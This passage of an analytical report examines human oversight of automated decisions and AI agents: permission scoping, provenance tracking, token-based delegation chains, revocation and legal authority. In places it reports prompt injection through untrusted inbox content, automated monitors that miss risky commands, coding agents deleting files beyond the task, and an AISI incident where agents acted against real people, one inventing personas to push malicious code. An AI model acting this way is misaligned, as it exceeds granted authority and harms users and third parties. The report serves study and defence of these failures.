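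Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether review works, and Anthropic's experiment shows that an organisation can run them on a large scale. The EDPS checklist also recommends them. The bank could slip in files where the score is low but the documents plainly support a loan, and count how often the clerks overrule the score. A clerk who catches 70% of such files still has about a 15% chance of catching nine or more out of ten, so one good month is weak evidence of a clerk's skill. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot crude fakes may still miss the kind of silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues used.

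Workload limits should help as well, because Anthropic's testers got worse as they went through more prompts. But they caught only about 17% even early in a session, so shorter sessions wouldn't have made them good reviewers. Limits also fail if managers reward speed. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts between 2016 and 2019, employees were supposed to check the notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded employees for the number of notices they processed, and many processed them without proper review. A limit of twenty files a day would protect an applicant only if the clerk could spend the whole day on them.

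The order of the work matters too. Researchers have proposed "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a problem before or while they receive a machine's advice. In the bank, the clerk could read the payslips and record a provisional decision before the score appears. The record would then include what the clerk thought before seeing the machine's answer, which a signature does not. The extra step would slow the clerk down, and a clerk in a hurry could still enter a guess.

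The last group of remedies moves oversight into the design of the system. Since August 2026, Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans, so a separate model reviews most risky commands and a person sees only some of them. In an earlier evaluation, this model missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, often because it mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. By Baum and Laux's test, this kind of automated review is part of human oversight only if a person sets its rules, watches what it misses and can step in.

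Baum and colleagues want a person to write an agenda for the agent in advance, partly because they think reviewing the overall pattern of an agent's actions is too coarse to prevent harm. They also note that an agenda can fail if the person leaves something out, if it loses its meaning when someone turns it into instructions, if the agent doesn't follow it, or if the later inspection misses the problem.

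One item on such an agenda is a condition for handing a case back to a person. In the loan example, this might do more than any control on the clerk. The bank could program its system to stop whenever the documents in a file conflict with the data behind the score, and to show the clerk the conflict. The EDPS suggests something similar for welfare systems that find a mismatch between recorded and declared income. But it warns that systems don't reliably detect cases they can't handle, so the bank has to build the handover and test it.

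Green would go further and require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A private bank has no equivalent of public approval, but it could produce the same kind of evidence. Lazcoz and de Hert would have organisations do so through data protection impact assessments, the risk studies that the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The bank could use old files, as in the test of how officers read scores, and compare clerks' decisions with and without the score. If the clerks do no better with the score, the bank has little reason to use it, no matter who signs the refusals.

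## Whether permissions capture what the person meant

When a company delegates a purchase to an agent, a list of permitted actions has to represent what the delegator wanted. Supporters of delegation controls consider that list a usable statement of the delegator's wishes. If a purchasing officer allowed laptops from two suppliers for up to 4,000 euros, they would count any order within those terms as authorised. Critics reply that an order can meet every term and still be unwanted, such as an order for two laptops with keyboards in the wrong language.

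In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish whether an order follows the rules from whether it is what the user wanted, two questions that people often merge. Anyone can check the invoice afterwards and get a yes or no answer on whether the order followed the rules, but whether it matched the user's intent can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it. They consider later feedback weak evidence of intent, since people judge a choice by how it turned out and tolerate results they never asked for.

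Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the word "verified". Verifiable Intent, the Mastercard and Google standard for agent purchases, cryptographically binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but without any claim to enforce them. They accept the engineering but criticise the name because it could mislead an auditor. They're probably right about the name but too pessimistic about feedback, because an officer who opens the box and finds the wrong keyboard knows it isn't what was requested, although by then the company has paid.

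*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's standing permissions to fit each request. This guarantees that the agent never exceeds its standing permissions, even if the software misinterprets the request. The harder guarantee, that the agent stays within the request itself, holds only if the software has interpreted the request correctly.

### The confused deputy

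Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic example of valid authority used for the wrong purpose. The incident happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. A compiler, the program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, kept usage statistics in its own directory. The operators therefore gave it a licence to write to files there.
2. The same directory held the company's billing records.
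3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory and agreed, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's solution was the capability, a credential that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no access to the billing records could not provide one for them.

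An agent that reads web pages and email while holding someone's authority is in much the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues treat hidden instructions in such content as a variant of Hardy's problem. For example, the agent is allowed to read the officer's inbox, but strangers can put text there. If that text contains instructions, the language model may follow them as if they came from the officer. The laptop agent might then order a more expensive model or change the delivery address.

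Stronger identity controls wouldn't reveal whose idea the order was. They would only confirm what is already true, that the agent is the right one, its token is valid, and the officer delegated the purchase.

Capabilities limit what a tricked agent can reach, but they help less than they would have at Tymshare. Zhou and Zhang point out that conventional software keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent chooses its next step from text that mixes the two. A web page can therefore still influence how the agent uses the capabilities it has.

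### Turning a request into a rule

Narrower permissions leave less room for misuse, but somebody has to write them. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft a formal rule from the person's plain-language instruction. The person then corrects and approves the rule, and conventional software enforces it. Plain language is good for describing tasks, but they consider it too imprecise to enforce alone, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different places.

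Imagine that the officer writes: "Get two decent laptops for the new designers from our usual suppliers, 4,000 euros at most. They start on Monday." A model might draft this:

```
permit  create order
when    product is "laptop"
and     supplier is A or B
and     units ordered for this task are at most 2
and     total cost of this task is at most 4,000.00 EUR
```

| Words in the request | What the rule contains | What it leaves out |
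|---|---|---|
| "4,000 euros at most" | A limit on the total | Whether the officer would rather spend less |
| "our usual suppliers" | A list of two suppliers | Whether a third would do if both are out of stock |
| "two laptops" | A product type and a maximum number | Whether one laptop is any use without the other |
| "decent", "for the new designers" | Nothing | Suitability for design work |
| "They start on Monday" | Nothing | Urgency, and what the officer would pay for speed |

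The rule would allow two slow laptops that arrive in three weeks. The officer should probably add a minimum amount of memory and a delivery date, but each addition replaces a judgment with a threshold. If neither supplier can deliver by Friday, a strict date blocks every order, even though the officer might have accepted Tuesday or paid 100 euros more for a courier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that many permission decisions depend on meaning in this way, so checking rules isn't enough.

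South and colleagues largely accept this, so they rely mainly on resource limits and treat instructions about the task as guidance. The limits then don't have to ensure that the system chooses well, only restrict the effects if it chooses badly. The claim that they can do this is much weaker than the claim that scope expresses the officer's will, and it's easier to defend.

In the loan case, even a perfect translation would capture only what the bank meant.

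### How accurate the translation is

South and colleagues left testing translation to future work. Several groups have since tested it, mostly on written access rules for staff and software users, which are tidier than an officer's message.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 such rules into code. A single prompt to a language model translated 15.3% of them correctly. A longer process that split each rule into parts, checked these against the organisation's own vocabulary and tested the code reached 50.3%. Even a coding-style failure counted as an error, but some errors were dangerous. With a single prompt, the model omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that had one. Models can also turn a rule about "the assigned nurse" into one that admits every nurse.

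Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report a much higher figure in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They checked whether each extracted rule expressed what its source sentence stated, and it did for 95.7% of 714 sentences. The same output matched a human annotator's version exactly for only 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The gap between the two studies is therefore partly due to different definitions of a correct rule.

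Habib and colleagues also had software write each rule back in English, so that a language model could compare it with the original. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and found 26 of the 31 errors. An English version of each rule might also help the officer, since "the agent may order up to two laptops from A or B" is easier to check than code.

A correct rule can still lose its limits when a system enforces it. The policy language that Habib and colleagues used can't express conditions, so their system keeps them as comments, which have no effect on enforcement. Their safer alternative leaves out any permission that has a condition, which blocks some legitimate work. Zhou and Zhang describe the same kind of loss with credentials. An approved policy may allow an agent to send one summary to one recipient, while the credential the mail service receives grants a general permission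 to send mail.

Requests also leave things unsaid. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a reviewer when the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete. In the laptop case, it might ask whether A and B are the only acceptable suppliers. In 89.0% of 200 test cases, the system's policy permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The reviewer can be a person or another model, but a model can only guess what the officer would answer.

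Results are worse when software has to work out the permissions from a description of the job. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 100 tasks at a fictional company.

| | General-purpose model with a few examples | Small model trained for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 42% | 23% |
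| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 11% | 21% |

Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any of the six settings tested.

A system could also learn from a person's earlier choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested a system that predicted which data users would share. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of the user's past decisions. An officer who has never bought laptops for designers would be closer to a user with no recorded decisions.

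Even a well-written rule depends on software recognising which tools it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools into everyday categories such as spending and deleting, then simulated rules forbidding each category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

These studies don't test how well the person confirming the rule would catch mistakes. South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss subtle errors and that longer policies are harder to check. People generally review agents' requests poorly, so it would be unwise to rely on their confirmation.

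### Tracking where content came from

Even a perfect rule can't show whether the officer or a web page prompted an order. Some researchers therefore record the origin of everything an agent reads and check that record before the agent acts. For the laptop purchase, this could work as follows:

1. Software labels the officer's request and the company's address book as trusted, and everything from the web as untrusted.
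2. The labels follow the data. A price copied from a supplier's page stays untrusted, and so does any total calculated from it.
3. When the agent proposes an order, the enforcement point checks the label on each part. The product and price may come from the supplier's page, but the delivery address may not.
4. If the address came from a web page, the software refuses the order or asks the officer.

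Zhou and Zhang survey several systems of this kind. One, CaMeL, separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which others. Another, Fides, also tracks which data is confidential. Zhou and Zhang's principle is that content may inform a decision but not authorize it. If a user lets an agent send a report to a partner's contact, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't add him to the permission.

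They also warn that limiting the form of an answer isn't enough. A source that can reply only "yes" or "no" could still release a confidential draft if asked whether to release it.

Surapani and colleagues want every tool call to pass a combined check of who delegated the authority and whether the content that prompted the request was allowed to use that authority. This check addresses the confused deputy problem directly because it supplies the information Hardy's compiler lacked.

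The approach can't block every action that untrusted content influenced, because an agent has to read about laptops to choose one. Someone has to decide, field by field, what a web page may determine. A supplier's false claim that a cheap model runs design software would still affect the choice, since the agent is supposed to read product descriptions. The labels also have to be preserved when an agent summarises several sources, but a summary can easily merge a fact from one source with an approval from another.

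Blocking an agent's action can also harm the user. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor rightly stops the process, and the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the permission itself to include a way to undo earlier steps. For the officer, that might mean authority to cancel the first laptop if software blocks the second.

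### Agents that exceed the request unprompted

Tracking origins does not prevent actions that no outside content prompted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless tasks in 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asked the agents to tidy a folder, and three of the four also deleted an old file that held the only copy of some working credentials. The agents had permission to delete files, and nobody had attacked them.

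In the three products that let agents proceed by default, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. In the fourth, which asks before continuing, they overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what was permitted, but did so 17.1% of the time when that passage was missing. This gives supporters some encouragement, because stating the limits changed the agent's behaviour. But people rarely list everything an agent shouldn't do, and agents seem to be poor at inferring the rest.

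The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network and had given them internet access to download tools. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

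The agents used a connection that AISI had deliberately opened, so they didn't break out of their test environment. Everyone involved presumably understood the connection's purpose, but a connection that lets an agent download a tool may also let it message a stranger. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because it hadn't previously been clear that they needed that instruction. Their access was therefore much broader than the authority AISI meant to give them.

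Critics can cite this as a clear case of permitted access and unwanted action. Supporters can reply that open internet access is hardly a scope, and that a list of approved download sites would have blocked much of what happened. AISI's response is more consistent with the supporters' view. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls and live monitoring to these exercises, and will require a reason for each grant of internet access. But a list of approved sites wouldn't block every unwanted action, because an agent might need a site such as GitHub for its tools and could also use it to contact the people who maintain them.

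The figure of 10 in 122 doesn't predict the rate in other settings. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

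### What evidence would settle the point

Counting the actions that go beyond a request doesn't show which of them the user would have wanted. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 episodes, compares the tools an agent uses with the minimum that the user's literal words require. It treats what the user would want as a separate question, and doesn't claim that every extra step is unwelcome. Yan's experiment supports that caution. Neither phoning the airport to confirm a flight nor posting publicly that the user was travelling was part of the assigned task, but of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 allowed the call and only seven allowed the post.

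A better test would use real purchases. Officers would write requests and approve the resulting rules, and agents would then propose orders. Before learning how an order turned out, each officer would say whether they wanted it. Researchers could sort the answers like this:

| | Officer wanted the order | Officer didn't want the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule permits it | The rule works | The critics' case |
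| Rule blocks it | Lost work | The rule works |

The most important figure would be the share of permitted orders that officers didn't want. Researchers could measure it first with simple rules, then with more detailed rules and clarifying questions, and finally with origin tracking. If the share fell close to zero without much lost work, scope would adequately express what the officer meant. If it levelled off well above zero, companies would need human judgment for the rest, or at least a cheap way to return the laptops.

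Bhatia and Neuman would object that an officer's answer isn't a perfect record of intent either. Researchers could ask some officers about the same order twice, a week apart. If officers contradicted themselves in one case out of ten, researchers couldn't reasonably expect a rule to match their wishes much more than nine times out of ten. Researchers should also report results separately for orders the company can cancel and orders it can't, because Bhatia and Neuman want the confidence a system needs before acting to depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. None of the studies above combined these measurements.

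## Whether authority can be traced and withdrawn across chains of agents

So far the officer has dealt with a single laptop agent, but that agent may hand parts of the job to others, such as one that compares prices and one that places orders. Some of these may belong to other companies. The supplier then gets an order from software the officer has never heard of. The supplier needs to know that the order is still made under the officer's authority, and the officer needs a way to call off the whole job.

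Some specialists think existing token standards can trace and withdraw authority across chains of agents. Whenever one agent passes work to another, the company's sign-in service can issue a new token that carries less authority and records the handover. Others think the link to the person who granted the authority weakens at each step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say that OAuth has no common rules for preserving or checking the record of a chain. They want to add such rules to OAuth, not replace it, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

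### Authority that only shrinks

Two formulas express the attenuation rule. Suppose n grants lead from the company to the agent that places the order. If Pᵢ is the set of actions that grant i permits and Lᵢ is its spending limit, the last agent has

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The first line is an intersection, so the agent may do only what every grant in the chain permits. If the company allows the officer 5,000 euros per order, the officer allows the laptop agent 4,000, and the laptop agent allows an ordering agent 2,000, the ordering agent can spend 2,000. If the laptop agent granted 9,000 by mistake, the ordering agent could still spend only 4,000.

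These formulas work for a single line of agents but not for a chain that branches. If the laptop agent gives two ordering agents 2,500 euros each, each amount is within the 4,000-euro limit, but together the agents can spend 5,000. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with an agent that is allowed to buy one item but sends out two buyers. The shared ledger that catches split orders also remedies this problem.

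### How a token records the chain

The OAuth token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues records a chain by placing one actor inside another. Shortened, the ordering agent's token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "purchasing officer 417",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering agent 31",
    "act": {
      "sub": "laptop agent 22"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, agent 31, is the current actor, and the most deeply nested, agent 22, is the earliest. An auditor can therefore read from the inside out to see that the officer's authority went first to agent 22 and then to agent 31.

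But a service that receives the token may consider only the main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only", so the nested record is much more useful for investigating an order than for stopping it. Suppose the company discovers at 11:00 that someone has tampered with laptop agent 22. The supplier can see agent 22 in the token, but the standard does not let it refuse the order for that reason. The company has to withdraw the ordering agent's authority separately or wait for that agent's token to expire.

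The record can also have gaps. If an agent requests a new token by presenting only the officer's token, it impersonates the officer and does not appear in the chain. Jones and colleagues provide a "may_act" field that names a party allowed to act for the user. The sign-in service can check this field before issuing a token, but somebody has to know in advance which agents will be needed.

Prasad and colleagues propose six profiles for recording chains. Some disclose every actor, while others disclose only a subset. Partial disclosure would suit a company that doesn't want its supplier to see how it organises its agents, but it also leaves the supplier with less to check.

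### Transaction tokens

Transaction tokens are a stricter way to pass authority along within one company. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes them as short-lived signed tokens that carry the user's identity and the details of a single transaction. When the laptop agent contacts the company's purchasing gateway, the gateway exchanges the agent's access token for a transaction token at a central token service. Each internal system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for this company's systems, then passes it on unchanged. The token service can issue a replacement with narrower permissions, but it can't widen them or change the user or the transaction number.

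Expiry times are an exception to this narrowing. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a transaction token to outlast the access token it came from, and a replacement to outlast the token it replaces, which strict attenuation would forbid. They want these tokens to last minutes at most and recommend limiting the number of replacements, so the extra time should be short. A company that ignored this advice could keep a transaction going long after the officer's grant had ended.

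A scheduled job inside the company can also request a transaction token on behalf of a user the job selects. If it selects the officer, the token would name the officer, who might know nothing about the request.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to chains of agents. The fields identifying the user and the first agent stay fixed for the whole transaction, while other fields show the current agent and count the handovers. A company can also rate how far it trusts each agent, and the chain keeps the lowest rating. If an outside assistant rated "low" triggers an internal billing agent rated "high", the transaction stays "low". Services are supposed to consider this information when deciding whether to accept a request. This fixes part of the problem with nested actors.

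In Raut's draft, however, the main actor field keeps the first agent's identity, while in token exchange the outermost actor is the current agent. Software written for one convention could check the wrong agent under the other. A token can also pass every check without leading back to a person when an agent starts a task by itself, because the user field then normally holds the agent's own identity.

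### Macaroons and OpenID Connect for Agents

Token exchange and replacement transaction tokens both need a central service at each handover. Macaroons, a credential format from 2014, don't. Whoever holds a macaroon can make a more restricted version and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This works through a chain of codes:

s₀ = f(k, identifier)

s₁ = f(s₀, "supplier A only")

s₂ = f(s₁, "at most 2,000 euros")

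Here k is the issuer's secret key, and f is a function whose output nobody can predict without its first input. The laptop agent holds s₁, adds the spending limit, and gives the ordering agent the list of restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. The ordering agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It would need s₁ to remove the spending limit, and it can't work out s₁ from s₂. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the chain and confirm that every restriction is still there.

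Macaroons work very well for attenuation but much less well for tracing, because a basic macaroon lists the restrictions without showing who added them. The issuer also has no record of the narrower versions, so it can't tell whose access to revoke. South finds that token exchange makes revocation simpler but adds delay, while macaroons and a similar format called Biscuits suit decentralised networks. For the laptop purchase, the central service seems worth a short delay because the company will sometimes need to stop an order.

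The cryptography also can't show that the restrictions are right. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with scopes selected by matching their meaning to the task. The macaroon ensures that authority doesn't grow, but a model may still select a scope that is too broad from the start.

South describes OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) as a proposal to standardise how tokens identify agents and their capabilities, and how services discover them. A common vocabulary would help a supplier understand a token from a company it has never dealt with, but the two companies would still have to agree on how either can withdraw a delegation in the chain.

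### Token lifetime and revocation messages

The AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interrupt them. In a chain of agents, that ability depends first on how long the agents' tokens last. An agent that makes ten calls a minute can still make 600 calls on a 60-minute token, or 50 on a five-minute one, if the overseer withdraws its authority just after it receives the token and no service rechecks the token.

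News of the withdrawal also takes time to arrive. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the number of operations that can still take place:

N = v × (T + d)

where v is the number of calls per minute, T is the token's lifetime and d is the delay before the revocation arrives. If the token service hears two minutes late, it may issue one more five-minute token just before the news comes. The agent could then make 10 × (5 + 2) = 70 calls. If each is an order, that is a lot of laptops.

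Shorter-lived tokens or live checks before each action reduce the figure but require more renewals or lookups. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. An agent with a 20-call credential can then make at most 20 calls, however fast it works. But the services that accept the credential have to share a count, or the agent could make 20 calls to each.

Revocation messages can shorten the delay. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify one another of security events in near real time. A newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a sign-in service send a connected service a command such as "Unauthorize" to end a user's session. These messages help only if the receiving services support and act on them. South still considers revocation largely unsolved for long delegation chains, especially with credentials that agents have narrowed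 offline, because there is no clear mechanism for communicating the withdrawal to everyone who holds a copy.

### Work already under way

What revocation achieves depends on how far an action has progressed. Zhou and Zhang work through the stages, which in the laptop case look like this:

| When the officer withdraws authority | What revocation achieves | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
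| The agent has not placed the order | Blocks it, once the services know | Nothing more for this order |
| The agent has stored data from the staff directory | Blocks further reading | Control how agents use and share the copy |
| The supplier has received the order but not completed it | Blocks new orders | Ask the supplier to cancel |
| The connection failed and nobody knows whether the order went through | Blocks a retry | Ask the supplier, and keep the money reserved until it answers |
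| The supplier has shipped the laptops | Nothing for this order | Arrange a return or refund |
| The agent has sent confidential information to an outsider | Blocks further messages | Limit the damage, since no one can recall the information |

The stop button therefore works only as well as the supplier's systems allow. A service may be able to cancel a request, recognise duplicates, or report whether a request succeeded, but many services can do only some of these.

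Uncertain outcomes are harder to manage with agents than with conventional software. After a failed connection, an ordinary program repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the supplier can recognise the duplicate. An agent may change its plan, for example by splitting the order in two or trying another tool, and the supplier would then see a new order. Zhou and Zhang therefore want records of pending requests, grants and reserved money shared across the whole workflow.

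Disclosure is the hardest case because it can't be reversed the way a payment can be refunded. If a bank's agent sends an applicant's payslips to an outside scoring service, withdrawing the agent's authority doesn't bring them back. A control that holds such a message before it goes out protects the applicant much more than a fast stop button.

### Withdrawing one link

The officer often wants to withdraw one delegation without shutting down everything. Suppose the laptop agent and a travel-booking agent share a payment agent, which uses another agent to file receipts. If the officer withdraws the laptop agent's delegation to the payment agent, software that simply follows the chain downwards would also disable the payment and receipts agents, and the company could no longer book travel.

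A system can also withdraw too little authority. If the payment agent gets its authority only from the laptop agent and has passed work to an agent at another firm, a system that covers only the company's own agents would leave the outside agent active after the laptop agent's authority is withdrawn.

Liu and colleagues treat the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow between them. The arrows start from parties that everyone involved trusts, such as the company. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it. When someone withdraws delegation e from graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

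T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some path reaches, and the backslash means "except those in". Software lists the reachable agents before the withdrawal, lists them again without e, and revokes the authority of any agent missing from the second list. In the first example, the payment agent keeps its authority because the path through the travel-booking agent remains. In the second, the payment agent and the outside agent both lose their authority.

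The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If the company withdraws both delegations to the payment agent, software that calculates each withdrawal separately will treat the other path as still open, so combining the results will not revoke the agent's authority. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on randomly generated graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

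They also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for agents. Following the chain downwards gave the right result only 35.7% of the time. Limiting revocation to one organisation was right 49.0% of the time and missed someone in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation. VERA's own method was always right, as expected, because the test used VERA's definition of lost authority as its standard, so the simpler methods' failures are more informative. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, so the percentages don't measure how often real companies would run into these problems.

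Even with 2,000 agents, finding those that lose authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took less than half a second. A service does this when a revocation arrives, not at every action.

VERA assumes that any one path of authorisation is enough. If the company requires both the purchasing and finance departments to authorise the payment agent, losing either should disable it, and VERA's formula would be wrong. Authority that depends on the path also needs a different rule. For example, the payment agent may keep its right to pay for travel, but it must not use that right to go on buying laptops. VERA also does not deliver the revocation messages, so the formula for N still applies.

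### Agents that serve several people

South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, but not everyone in the channel is allowed to see it. If someone asks about the budget, the agent could reveal colleagues' salaries without exceeding the CFO's permissions.

A safe rule would let the agent use only information that every reader may see. If Uᵢ is what member i may read, the agent may draw on U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ. This applies the attenuation formula to an audience. With forty people in the channel, the intersection may contain little useful information, so companies will be tempted to allow more. South notes that finer-grained access rules can help but are hard to set up.

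A shared agent is also harder to stop. Under VERA's rule, it keeps working after one member withdraws, as long as another member's delegation remains. That seems right for the team, but the agent may still hold information it obtained with the departing member's permissions, which the company has to deal with separately.

### Agents that outlast their creator's job

Some tasks take longer than any session. South describes an agent that spends weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. The agent needs a lasting identity separate from that of the person who started it. An attacker who took over that identity could use it for a long time.

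If the person who started an agent leaves the company, disabling the agent immediately may leave its task unfinished, so that a new employee has a laptop but no payroll record, for example. Letting the agent continue leaves it unsupervised. South recommends transferring ownership and not tying an agent's management to a single user. The new owner should review the agent's task and limits and then issue a new grant, because editing the old one would make it look as though the new owner had approved earlier actions.

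When the task ends, the company should remove the agent's identity as well as its tokens. South warns that an agent with revoked tokens may still have a registration and trusted connections that someone could reactivate. In a proposed extension of SCIM, the account-management standard, a delete command would remove the agent's identity. The company would then have to make sure every connected system also removed the agent's permissions.

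### Chains that cross organisations

The case for existing standards is weakest when a chain of agents extends beyond one company. South gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No one sign-in service covers all three, and transaction tokens work only within one organisation's trust domain, meaning the systems that share its security policies.

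A pattern called identity and authorization chaining would connect them. The agent takes a token from one organisation's sign-in service to another's, which issues its own token identifying both the original user and the agent. The supplier could then trace the laptop order back to officer 417. But the supplier's service would issue the final token, so the company couldn't cancel it alone. The company could refuse to start new exchanges and ask the supplier to revoke the token.

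Checking the chain may also require companies to reveal more than they want to. VERA's proofs let an outsider confirm a revocation without contacting a central authority. In tests, though, the proofs were about two-thirds the size of the full signed record, so a supplier that checked one might learn a lot about the company's other agents. VERA also can't handle an organisation that signs contradictory evidence, so contracts and audits would have to cover that risk.

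### Where the draft standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several proposals for chains of agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications have useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. For example, the specifications use the actor field in conflicting ways.

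| Proposal | Authors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones and colleagues | Published standard since 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group draft, revised in July 2026. By August the group had reached consensus and planned to submit it for final review in December |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft from May 2026, with an expiry date of 23 November |
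| Verifiable actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Draft from June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December. An April version was addressed to a different working group |
| Actor profile | McGuinness | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |

IETF drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so an expiry date doesn't mean anyone has rejected the idea. But anyone can submit an individual draft, and many never become standards. A company building a chain of agents now can use token exchange, which is a finished standard, and can probably add transaction tokens soon. For the rest, it has to write its own rules and persuade its suppliers to follow them.

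## Whether a record of delegation settles who is responsible

Suppose the laptop agent places an order for 6,000 euros and the company refuses to pay because nobody there wanted to spend that much. The token leads back through agent 22 to officer 417, so everyone knows who delegated the purchase. They can still disagree about whether the company owes the money, whether the officer is at fault, and whether the agent's vendor should bear some of the loss.

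Technical proposals often promise accountability through a record of delegation. Blackburn and colleagues describe theirs as "provable evidence" of who granted authority and within what limits. Lawyers answer that such a record is only evidence. A court uses it to find out what happened, then applies the rules of contract, agency and liability to decide who pays. Blackburn and colleagues partly accept this, since they leave responsibility for a company's policy settings "subject to applicable law and contractual allocation". The two sides mostly disagree about how much is left to decide once a good record exists.

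### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. English and American law recognise several ways this can happen, and most other legal systems have something similar.

- Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent. The company told the officer to spend up to 5,000 euros per order.
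- Apparent authority comes from what the principal led the other party to believe. If the company has paid the officer's larger orders without complaint, the supplier may reasonably assume that the officer can place them.
- Ratification is approval after the fact. If the company learns that an order was too large and keeps the laptops anyway, the order binds it.

A delegation token records actual authority. It doesn't show how the company has treated the supplier, and it may have expired before anyone ratifies anything.

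Even actual authority doesn't match a token's scope exactly. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) explains that actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants. An officer who asks for laptops has probably authorised the delivery charge too, even if the scope doesn't mention it. But authority is also limited by its purpose, so an agent who uses it for private ends exceeds it, even if each act is of a permitted kind. Courts have distinguished an employer's errand from a servant's own "frolic" since an English case of 1834.

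### Why software is not a legal agent

Wu quotes the orthodox view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A legal agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. The agent agrees to act, owes the principal loyalty, and may be liable for claiming authority they don't have. A program can't do any of this. The "actor" field in a token therefore describes something that the law generally regards as a tool.

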